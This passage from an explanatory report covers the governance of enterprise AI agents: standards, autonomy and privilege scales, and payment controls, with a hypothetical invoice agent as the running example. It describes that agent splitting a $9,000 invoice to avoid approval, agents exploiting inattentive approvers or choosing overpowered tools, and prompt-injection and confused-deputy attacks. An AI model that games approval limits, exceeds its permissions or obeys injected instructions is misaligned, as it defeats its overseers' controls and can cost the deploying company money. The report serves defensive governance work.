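The planned control overlays would be more immediately useful. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), a project page renamed in October 2026, lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The only draft control text on the page is a January outline for predictive AI, which includes credit models, so a company still has to select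 controls for its invoice agent from the full catalogue.

NIST has made more progress on identity. In an August post, it argued that many of the problems with agents' identities have troubled identity management for decades, and that deployers should build on existing standards. On 27 October, it published ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. An agent's permissions should also be determined separately from its decisions about what to try. For the invoice agent, this would mean that the payment system refuses a forbidden transfer even if the model requests it. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

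On 16 October, NIST and two other American agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. This was the biggest departure from the usual cybersecurity assumption that the system is the target of an incident, because the practices treat the system as the source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they introduce the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

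The word "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do. Splitting the bill was probably not a control incident if a fraudster's email or a clerk told the invoice agent to do it, but it was one if the agent did it unprompted to save time, provided that $9,000 counts as significant. The definition doesn't include motive, so an agent that misread a two-page invoice as two bills might qualify too, and the company itself would still have to separate error from misalignment.

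The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although deployers can also use them. NIST may extend the idea to its general incident guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a two-part revision, one part on cybersecurity incidents and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

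A supplier may offer a certificate as evidence that it manages AI well. The certificate is usually based on ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must define which activities the system covers, assess and treat the risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, audit itself and have senior management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

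ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, is guidance on assessing the risks. It applies ISO's general risk standard to AI and includes the level of automation as a source of risk. Organisations can't be certified against it because it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

To certify a company under 42001, an outside auditor compares its practice with the standard and with the company's own procedures. Suppose the invented company has promised to test the invoice agent after every model change. The auditor wouldn't normally test the agent, but might ask for the test records for the last three changes and find that one test is missing. The company would then have to correct this, even if the agent had worked perfectly throughout.

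A certificate is reasonable evidence that an organisation has procedures and mostly follows them. It is weak evidence of how much risk remains, because the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company willing to lose $100,000 a month to payment errors could have an orderly management system and still run a dangerous agent. A certificate is also limited in scope. A software maker's certificate may cover the department that builds its products but not the service that runs the customer's agent, and it never covers how the customer uses that agent.

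### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it classifies systems mainly by intended use. It prohibits a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. Others are intended for listed uses, such as recruitment, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and marking exams. The Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their level of autonomy, but neither autonomy nor privilege decides whether a system is high-risk.

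These classifications can be the opposite of what a security team would expect. An agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, even if it can only read applications and the recruiter makes every decision. The invoice agent pays out $460,000 a month without review but is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. If the company then used the same agent to score its clerks on how quickly they approve invoices, the agent would become high-risk without gaining any permissions, because evaluating workers' performance is on the list. The company could also take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, because it had changed the agent's intended purpose.

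The Act has good reason to classify systems by intended use. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and if an agent wrongly ranks a job applicant last, the applicant loses the job no matter how few permissions the agent has. Intended use is also easier to establish in advance than autonomy. But the classification was not designed to measure how much money a company could lose through its own agent.

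The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

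### Choosing and combining frameworks

The company should start with the law because compliance isn't optional. If it operates in the EU, it should check each agent's use against the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and check again whenever the use changes. The result only determines which legal duties apply, so the company shouldn't relax an agent's payment limit just because the agent isn't high-risk under the Act.

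The Five Eyes agencies are right that companies should secure AI agents through their existing security practice. If an agent starts making unauthorized payments outside working hours, the people on call need to know that it exists and how to revoke its bank credential, because a separate AI committee that meets once a month can't respond in time.

For risks without an attacker, the company can use either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 23894, and would gain little from adopting both in full. NIST's is free and strong on testing. The ISO text suits a company that already runs its risk management on ISO standards. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 costs money and takes staff time, so it makes most sense for a business whose customers ask for it. Singapore's IMDA framework adds advice specific to agents. A bank would also need its operational risk process.

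Whatever it chooses, the company should keep one record for each agent. The invoice agent's record could list its intended use, its credentials and limits, the results from Measure, the risks nobody has measured, the owner and the next review date. If the lawyers, the security team and the risk manager kept separate lists, the security team might consider the plan to score clerks harmless because it requires no new permissions, and the lawyers might never hear of it.

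The company still couldn't use that record to compare the invoice agent with its other agents. The Five Eyes guidance and the NIST and ISO frameworks don't provide a scale for autonomy or privilege, and the EU AI Act works without one, so the company has to find a scale elsewhere or write its own.

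## Rating an agent's autonomy

Companies can choose from many autonomy scales, the oldest of which come from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, gives a scale of ten levels, from an operator who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. A single scale like this works badly for a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another to a person.

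*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. An invoice agent, for example, might gather and analyse information by itself for every invoice, while a person chooses the action when an invoice exceeds $5,000.

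The best-known autonomy scale is for cars. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE, an association of automotive engineers, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). According to the American standards institute ANSI, the main division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 the driver does at least part of the driving, and from level 3 the system does all of it while switched on.

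Two of SAE's rules are useful for agents. A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. It also describes the role the design expects a person to play, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver.

The same level number can mean very different things on different scales. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) proposes six levels, modeled on the car standard, for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. At his level 2, a person approves a plan and the agent carries out the whole batch. At level 2 in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), the agent only prepares an action and a person approves its submission. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale, on which level 2 agents send email and run commands by themselves. A buyer can therefore learn little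 from a vendor's "level 2 agent" label unless the vendor names the scale.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it work without its user. They treat this as the developer's choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple one has high autonomy if it runs unattended. Their five levels take their names from the user's role. The invoice agent could work at any of them:

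| Level and user's role | How the invoice agent would work | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | A clerk opens an invoice and asks the agent to find the order | (lowest level) |
| L2, collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the queue, and the clerk can take over any invoice | The agent plans and works on tasks of its own |
| L3, consultant | The agent works through the queue and asks the clerk how to treat unusual suppliers | The user requests changes instead of taking over the work |
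| L4, approver | The agent stops only for a missing password, a failure or a payment that needs approval | The agent no longer asks for advice |
| L5, observer | The agent pays everything while the clerk reads the log | The user can only switch the agent off |

Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user in both cases. In Feng and colleagues' example of an agent writing a research report, an L3 agent may ask the user, as a consultant, what they want from the report. An L4 agent picks a format and asks the user, as an approver, to confirm it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could exploit their inattention to gain more autonomy.

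At L5, the user can't give the agent any input. An agent that runs unattended all month therefore falls just short of L5 if a clerk can still pause it and correct its work.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding a tool that edits a database. A company buying an agent could reasonably trust such a certificate more than the vendor's own label.

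The proposed test has a weakness. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is rated L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, a standby user gives more help in each round, starting with approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help needed determines the level.

Suppose the invoice agent must handle 95% of invoices correctly, and it manages 93% alone and 96% with an approver. The test would rate it L4. A worse agent that needed regular advice to reach 95% would be rated L3, even if its deployer had set it to pay every invoice unattended. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but the company also needs to know whether the agent will wait for that help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem more broadly, noting that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

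### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, deal with this confusion by giving each system two ratings. They work at ExxonMobil, which built the method on a risk process it had already used for two years. The capability rating describes what a system can do, and the allowed autonomy rating describes what the company authorises it to do:

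| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Carries out a single bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people carry it out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Acts under supervision; actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other mitigation |
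| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each action |
| 5 | Runs an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | Makes its own decisions within policies set in advance |

Capability sets an upper limit on permission, so a system rated C3 can get at most A3. The company then decides whether it accepts the risk at a given level. If it doesn't, it considers the next level down:

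allowed autonomy = the highest level, up to the capability rating, at which the company accepts the risk

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system. A company may also choose a lower level than the formula permits, for example while staff gain experience with the agent.

Suppose the invoice agent has a capability rating of C4. With the duplicate check, its expected losses stay within the board's limit of $1,000 a month, so A4 passes. Without the check, losses would exceed the limit and the company would move the agent down to A3. But the estimate leaves out split invoices, because nobody had thought of them. Zheng and colleagues leave the estimate of risk to a company's existing questionnaires, so the rating will miss any risk the questionnaires omit.

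Zheng and colleagues' main example is a deployed system that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialised agents. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", the system locates a gap, reads the logs to find the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. They rate it C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the work, but allow it only A3 because a badly run repair could corrupt downstream data. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene or reverse them.

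A second system helps engineers make decisions about oil and gas wells. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

These examples show that ExxonMobil can apply the method to real systems. They are weak evidence that it prevents harm, because Zheng and colleagues report no error or incident rates and no comparison with systems governed differently. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often two people give the same system the same rating, and they leave that question to future work.

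Zheng and colleagues justify the A3 decision partly by saying that the repairs are reversible. But they also warn that an uncontrolled repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing, in which case staff wouldn't know to reverse it.

### Rating the invoice agent

Suppose two employees separately rate the invoice agent on Feng and colleagues' scale. The first chooses L4 because the agent waits for approval under a condition the company set. The second chooses L5 because the agent handles 1,840 of the 2,000 invoices (92%) without approval.

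The first employee has a better case if the invoices are measured by value. The 160 large invoices add up to more than $800,000, so the $460,000 that the agent pays without approval is less than 37% of the total value. The choice between L4 and L5 affects the agent's risk rating, because *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) maps L4 to medium risk and L5 to high.

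The autonomy rating could also affect who pays for a mistake. The think tank interface proposes shifting responsibility towards developers when an agent's autonomy significantly limits the user's control, much as British law does for automated vehicles. Under such a rule, the company using the agent would have a reason to argue for L5 after a loss, even if it had argued for L4 when seeking approval.

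The two employees could also disagree about how to rate the agent on ExxonMobil's scales. The first rates it C3 because it follows matching rules. The second rates it C4 because the company told it to clear the queue and it found its own way to do that. A C3 rating limits the agent to A3, where every action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other mitigation. The agent makes small payments without approval, and the company may be unable to recover a transfer. A C3 rating therefore permits these payments only if the payment limit and the duplicate check count as mitigation.

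If they don't count, the agent already operates at A4 and breaks the rule that permission can't exceed capability. Raising its capability rating to C4 would remove the conflict without making any payment safer. A manager who wants the agent approved therefore has a reason to overstate its capability.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the company rates each action separately, as SAE does with the features of a car:

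| Action | User's role | Allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Record a match in the ledger | Observer (L5) | A3, because staff can reverse the entry |
| Pay an invoice of up to $5,000 | Observer (L5) | A3 if the limit and duplicate check count as mitigation, otherwise A4 |
| Pay an invoice of more than $5,000 | Approver (L4) | A3, because a person approves it |

Reavis worries that separate ratings could make a framework unwieldy. Three rows are manageable, but an agent with fifty tools would need some grouping.

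The $9,000 invoice payment belonged in the last row of the table. By splitting it in two, the agent moved it to the row above, where nobody had to approve it. The agent in effect raised its own autonomy from L4 to L5 for that payment, although the company hadn't changed any setting.

### How ratings go wrong

Even separate ratings can describe a limit that no software enforces. Suppose the $5,000 limit is written only in the agent's instructions, while its bank credential allows payments of any size. The company would record that a person approves large payments, but the agent could still send $50,000 without asking. Reavis argues that software has to enforce such limits because a written policy can't stop an action. He estimates that most organisations using agents lack this enforcement, but his evidence is conversations and unnamed surveys.

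An assessor also has to find out whether the agent decides when to stop. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the agent at a fixed step regardless of its output, from an escalation, in which the agent decides to ask for help. A rule that every invoice above $5,000 goes to a person is a checkpoint. An instruction to ask about any invoice that looks odd is an escalation, and it works only if the agent notices that something is odd. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owner. Until the company has tested an escalation, it would be safer to rate the agent as if the escalation didn't exist.

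Adding a sub-agent can make a rating wrong even if the main agent doesn't change. Suppose the company has a second agent review large invoices, to save the eight hours a month its human reviewer spends on them. Safin and Balta point out that replacing a person with a sub-agent raises the system's autonomy. But Feng and colleagues define a user as a human or an AI, so the invoice agent could keep its L4 rating with no human approving any payment. The company's record should therefore state who or what approves payments, as well as the autonomy level.

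Rating each sub-agent separately can understate what the whole system can do. In ExxonMobil's data system, each specialised agent has a capability of C3, but the whole system is C4 because the planning comes from the way the agents work together. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the combined system. Liu and colleagues assign risk tiers differently, giving a group of agents the highest tier of any member. If that rule were applied to capability, the data system would be rated C3, which leaves out what the agents can do together. Both approaches require a complete list of agents, including any that a vendor has built into a product without drawing attention to them.

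### What makes a limit binding

Zheng and colleagues compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs permission. Shajari (2026) explains the limits of this comparison in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. An employee with access to a bank account may leave the money alone out of professional judgement, loyalty or fear of dismissal, but a company can't assume that an agent will hold back for any of these reasons. The allowed level records the company's decision but doesn't by itself restrict the agent.

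Zheng and colleagues describe the gap between the two ratings as a deliberate governance choice. A wide gap also makes the company more dependent on its controls, even though it may look like a safety margin. An image-recognition model rated C1 couldn't plan a way around an approval step, but a C4 agent restricted to giving advice might be able to if it still had a payment tool. To enforce A2 for the invoice agent, the company would have to remove that tool.

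At A3 the agent keeps the tool, so other controls have to block the payments it isn't allowed to make. ExxonMobil's data system passes the user's identity to each tool, which can use it to refuse a request. The system also limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop, which can stop a runaway process. Its logs can't be altered, but they only help people find out what happened. Zheng and colleagues say that these controls prevent an unauthorised move to A4, but they don't report a test in which the system tried to make one.

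Shajari places the decisive check at the point where an action takes effect. For the invoice agent, that could be a separate payment service that holds the bank credential. The agent could only submit requests, and the service would refuse any payment that the rules didn't explicitly permit. The service would check each request again just before sending the money, because an approval can go out of date. In Shajari's example, the agent's limit falls while a trading order waits in a queue, and the check rejects the order because the order relies on the old limit.

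The payment service would also have to apply the $5,000 limit to each purchase order's total, so that it rejects the second half of the split invoice. If the agent tried four instalments of $2,250, the service would reject the third, but $4,500 would already have left the account.

Even this total depends partly on the agent, which matches invoices to orders. If it assigned the second $4,500 to another open order from the same supplier, the service would treat both payments as within the limit. To prevent this, the company could have other software check the match, or add a monthly limit for each supplier, though a supplier limit would also delay legitimate payments to the busiest suppliers.

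Shajari tested the approach on a simulated trading system, where the check rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the simulated broker. The tests cover one kind of work, and Shajari doesn't claim they show that the approach can prevent harmful behaviour in general. Shajari also warns that writing a requirement into the system gives no protection if software can't reliably observe or enforce it. Software can't reliably enforce "Don't split invoices to avoid approval", for example, because the rule depends on why the agent made two payments. It can check the limit per purchase order without knowing the reason, but the limit works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

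## Rating an agent's privilege

Before relying on a payment limit, a company has to find out what else its agent can access. It can start with the agent's list of permissions, though the list often understates what the agent can do.

### Least privilege and least agency

Security teams try to give each person and program only the access that the job requires, a principle called least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels:

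- **Tools:** the invoice agent needs a payment tool but not a tool for creating suppliers.
- **Timing:** the payment tool could stay locked until an invoice matches an order.
- **Details of each call:** the tool could accept only certain amounts and payees.
- **Data returned:** a search for one order shouldn't bring back the whole price list.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that reads scanned invoices shouldn't receive the payment tool.

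A company that checked only the first level would treat a payment tool with a $5,000 limit the same as one with no limit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task instead of its lasting identity. The invoice agent would then lose access to the bank whenever it had nothing to pay. Deciding what access a task needs is difficult, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) warn in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that estimates can be too narrow or too broad.

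OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the main risks of agentic applications. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The research firm Forrester uses the same term in AEGIS, its security framework for agents. TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* explains that least privilege limits access to resources, while least agency limits an agent's ability to make decisions and act.

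Under least privilege, the invoice agent keeps a tool for payments of up to $5,000 because its job requires one. Under least agency, the company would also ask whether the agent needs to make the decision to pay. Ordinary software could pay every invoice that matches its order exactly and leave the agent only the mismatches.

OWASP's older entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into forwarding private messages. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads, by logging in with read-only permission, or by requiring the user to press "send". The first two remedies reduce privilege and the third reduces autonomy. Least agency covers all three, so it is a good design rule. It would make a poor rating, though, because a company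 couldn't tell from a single agency score whether to reduce privilege or autonomy.

### What to record

The company can start with one row for each system the agent uses. IMDA's risk factors suggest four things to record: whether the agent can read or write, whether the system is internal or external, how sensitive the data is, and whether staff can reverse the agent's actions. The company should add whose identity the agent uses and how long its credential lasts. The invoice agent's record might look like this:

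| System | Access | Location | Sensitive data | Can staff reverse the harm? | Identity | Credential lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read | Internal, but outsiders can write to it | Some | Not a leak | A clerk's | Until the clerk leaves |
| Purchase orders | Read | Internal | Prices | Not a leak | The agent's own | One hour |
| Ledger | Read and write | Internal | Yes | Yes, if an entry is wrong | The agent's own | One hour |
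| Bank | Write | External | Yes | Often not | The agent's own | One year |

The company still needs a scale, and three levels may be enough. Privilege could be low if an agent reads only non-sensitive data, medium if it reads sensitive data or makes changes that staff can reverse, and high if it can do something that staff may be unable to reverse. An agent would get the level of its most serious row, so the bank connection makes the invoice agent's privilege high.

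The credential's lifetime matters most after a theft. A thief who copied the agent's bank key could use it for up to a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. A one-hour key would limit the thief to an hour at most. It would do little against someone who manipulated the agent itself, because the agent would keep obtaining new keys.

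Some agents have no list of tools to rate. A computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, and IMDA notes that it can do anything a person could do with them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that fine-grained permission systems don't suit many of these agents. For these agents, the company should record everything the account on the computer can open.

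### Borrowed accounts

The first row of the table is probably wrong. The agent reads the mailbox by logging in as a clerk, so it can also send email in the clerk's name. If the same login opens the supplier records, the agent can edit those too. To rate the agent's privilege, the company has to find out everything the clerk's account allows, including actions unrelated to invoices.

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. But the user has logged in with an older type of access token, which gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can reach. Because the assistant's access depends on the user's,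 the same assistant would have a different rating for each user.

Ratings of borrowed accounts also go out of date even when the agent doesn't change. If the clerk is promoted to manager and can now approve large invoices, the agent can approve them too. The company can't easily cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. After an incident, the logs may show only the clerk's name, so investigators can't tell whether the clerk or the agent acted.

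Like NIST, IMDA therefore wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent. It also wants the records to show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. An agent that acts for a user can still have its own identity if the user delegates part of their access to it, such as permission to read one project for an hour.

A separate identity makes an agent easier to rate but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In an accounts department that segregates duties, this rule would prevent any single clerk from setting up the invoice agent. Someone senior enough to hold all the permissions the agent needs could still set it up, so the rule doesn't restore the segregation.

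The tools also have to check which agent is calling them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers (programs that provide tools to agents) that don't make this check. Anyone who can reach such a server can use the access someone else granted it. If the company's payment service worked this way, every agent that could reach it could pay suppliers, and the company would have to rate all of them as having that privilege.

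### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still act for the wrong person. In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, neither of which a normal user could do. The organisation had given the agent broad access to reduce friction, and reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment.

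The agent is a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker doesn't need to steal the agent's password or break into the finance system. The agencies add that an ordinary employee with few permissions can exploit a powerful agent in the same way, without compromising any tool.

The company should therefore record who can send requests to the agent, as well as what the agent can do. The invoice agent accepts email from anyone who knows its address, so people other than the company's clerks could influence its payments, even though only clerks have accounts.

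One remedy is to carry out each request with the permissions of the person who made it. OWASP recommends this for agents that act for individual users. If a clerk who can't approve large invoices asked an agent to approve one, the finance system would refuse. The remedy doesn't work for a request emailed by a supplier, because the supplier has no permissions in the company's systems. Somebody has to verify the request another way, such as by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

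### Working out effective privilege

Effective privilege is everything an agent can cause, including through repeated small actions, chained tools and other agents. Parkinson and colleagues define a similar idea, effective authority, as the set of operations an agent can cause on each resource, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. That definition would cover the borrowed mailbox. It doesn't include how often the agent can repeat an operation, which matters a lot for payments.

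The invoice agent's permission reads "payments of up to $5,000". The limit applies to each payment, so the greatest loss in a day is

largest payment × number of payments before something stops the agent

If the agent made 100 payments of $4,900 in a day, it would send out $490,000 without breaking the limit. The number of payments wouldn't look suspicious either, because the agent normally pays about 88 invoices a day (1,840 over 21 working days). It could also keep making payments until the account was empty. A limit on each purchase order wouldn't prevent the 100 payments if the agent spread them over 100 open orders.

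Suppose the payment service refuses to send more than $25,000 a day without approval. The agent could then make five payments of $4,900, for a total of $24,500, and the service would refuse the sixth. Ordinary business would still fit:

$460,000 ÷ 21 working days ≈ $22,000 a day

On a day with 20% more invoices than usual, the total would be about $26,300, so a few invoices would have to wait or go to a person. The cap must also apply to the whole bank account, because two copies of the agent with separate caps could pay out $50,000.

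The agent's privilege is still rated high with the cap, because staff may be unable to recover a transfer. But the company can record beside the rating that the agent can lose at most $25,000 a day through unapproved payments. The cap is weaker against slow losses. It is about $3,000 above ordinary daily volume, so small unauthorised payments could total $65,000 a month without delaying any genuine ones.

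### Adding a second agent

Suppose the company adds a second agent that updates suppliers' bank details on request. It reads emails from suppliers and edits their records, but has no access to the bank. Staff can correct a wrong entry, so the agent's privilege is medium when rated on its own.

The invoice agent reads those records to determine where to send money. If an attacker gets the second agent to change a supplier's account number, the invoice agent will pay the supplier's next genuine invoice to the attacker. The amount is right, the order exists and the invoice isn't a duplicate, so none of the existing controls stops the payment.

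The $25,000 cap no longer limits the loss, because the invoices that go to a person are also at risk. A reviewer who checks the amount and the order, but not the account number, would approve them as usual. In the worst case, the attacker changes every supplier's details and receives all the money the company pays out:

($460,000 + more than $800,000) ÷ 21 working days = more than $60,000 a day

This could continue until a supplier complained about a missing payment. The company should therefore raise the second agent's privilege rating to high, even though that agent can't make payments. If a person confirmed each change with the supplier before it took effect, the agent could only propose new details and its rating could go back to medium.

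*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a general way to find such links. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads. The agent that updates bank details can therefore influence the invoice agent, and its reach includes whatever the invoice agent can do. If two agents can exchange messages, Parisel assumes that influence runs both ways, because even a reply may contain instructions. In that case, the invoice agent could ask the other agent to change bank details.

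A large company may have thousands of such links, so Parisel keeps only those above a threshold. The score depends on how far apart two resources are in the company's structure, drawn as a tree with the whole company at depth 0 and its departments at depth 1:

score = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and the sensitivity factor runs from 1 to 2. A link's score is the highest score among the relevant pairs of resources. For resources in different departments, D is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. For two resources in the finance department, D is at least 1 and the score is at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

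This formula could miss the link between the two agents in the example. If everything they use belongs to the finance department, a company that set its threshold at 0.5 to find links between departments would not detect it. Parisel says the score measures distance and sensitivity, not the severity of an action, and leaves the threshold to the company. A company with only a few agents would be safer listing every case where one agent writes something that another reads.

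### Why combinations matter

The two agents are dangerous together because one can change an account number and the other can send money to it. A single agent can also combine permissions that would be fairly safe apart. For example, an agent can leak private data directly only if it can both read the data and send it out.

Parkinson and colleagues discuss two published ideas about such combinations. The "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. In one reported case, somebody put a malicious instruction in a public GitHub project, and an agent that read it copied its user's private projects into public view. The Agents Rule of Two is broader, since it counts any action that changes something, as well as communication with the outside. An agent may have any two of the three properties in one session but not all three:

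| Agent | Reads untrusted input | Reads sensitive data | Acts externally or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds overcharging in contracts | Yes, suppliers' wording | Yes | No |
| Pays the rent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pays invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updates bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two agents break the rule. The company could split the invoice agent in two, so that one part reads the emails and passes only a supplier number, an order number and an amount to the part that pays. It would be hard to pass hidden instructions through three numbers, but a false amount could still get through.

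Parkinson and colleagues would treat even the divided agent with suspicion. In their proposed system, each property stays with a session after the agent gives up the permission, because the agent may still remember what it read, and sub-agents inherit the properties too. Agents also pay for extra permissions from a limited budget, at a price that rises as they approach the forbidden combination:

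price multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the three properties present)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. The idea is attractive because an agent could compare prices and choose a less powerful tool, but nobody has yet shown that agents would do so reliably. The system also can't follow data that one agent passes to an unrelated one, so a company could technically comply with the rule while two agents together had all three properties.

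The rule identifies routes for an attacker better than it measures privilege. The rent agent passes because it reads nothing from outsiders, but it can still empty an account. A company should use the rule only to raise an agent's rating.

### How common excess permissions are

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers more evidence on agents' tools and choices than on how many companies give their agents too much access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP plugins and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. These are powerful permissions, but a plugin that fetches web pages needs the network, so the figures don't show how much of the access was unnecessary.

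A test that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring excess privilege. It gave 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios, and six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. This suggests that a company shouldn't leave a powerful tool available and rely on the agent to choose a weaker one. Parkinson and colleagues also report that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Most of those workflows were ordinary scripts, so excess privilege isn't unique to AI.

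People don't reliably correct excess privilege. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people without a professional software background. Those who wrote their own permission rules were less protected than those who didn't. Most of their rules told the agent to ask first, and someone had approved most of the overreach that went ahead. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a similar problem with the "Always Allow" button, which can gradually give an agent more access than its user intended.

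Permissions also grow without anyone approving the change. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all the applications that connect agents to MCP servers switch on new tools automatically when a server adds them. If a server added a tool for deleting projects, the agent would get it immediately. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that new features bring requests for more permissions, but nobody withdraws those permissions when the features are removed.

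A company can check its agents by comparing the permissions they hold with the ones they use. Suppose the invoice agent's ledger account allows 20 operations, and the logs show that the agent used only six last quarter. The other 14 are candidates for removal, but the accounts payable team should review them first, because the agent may need some only at the end of the year.

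## Combining the ratings into a risk tier

After a company removes the permissions its agent doesn't need, it still has to decide how closely to supervise the agent's use of the rest. A common method is to put each agent in a risk tier, usually low, medium or high, and attach controls and approvals to each tier. The autonomy and privilege ratings aren't enough to determine the tier. The invoice agent has high privilege and works at L4 or L5, depending on who assesses it, but neither rating reflects how difficult the work is or how many people a mistake would affect.

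### Singapore's list of factors

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework lists nine factors that affect the likelihood or impact of a harm. A company could fill in the list for the invoice agent like this:

| Factor | Affects | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the work | Impact | Low, because it pays out money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads prices and the ledger |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes to the ledger and makes payments |
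| Reversibility | Impact | Staff can correct the ledger but often can't recover a payment |
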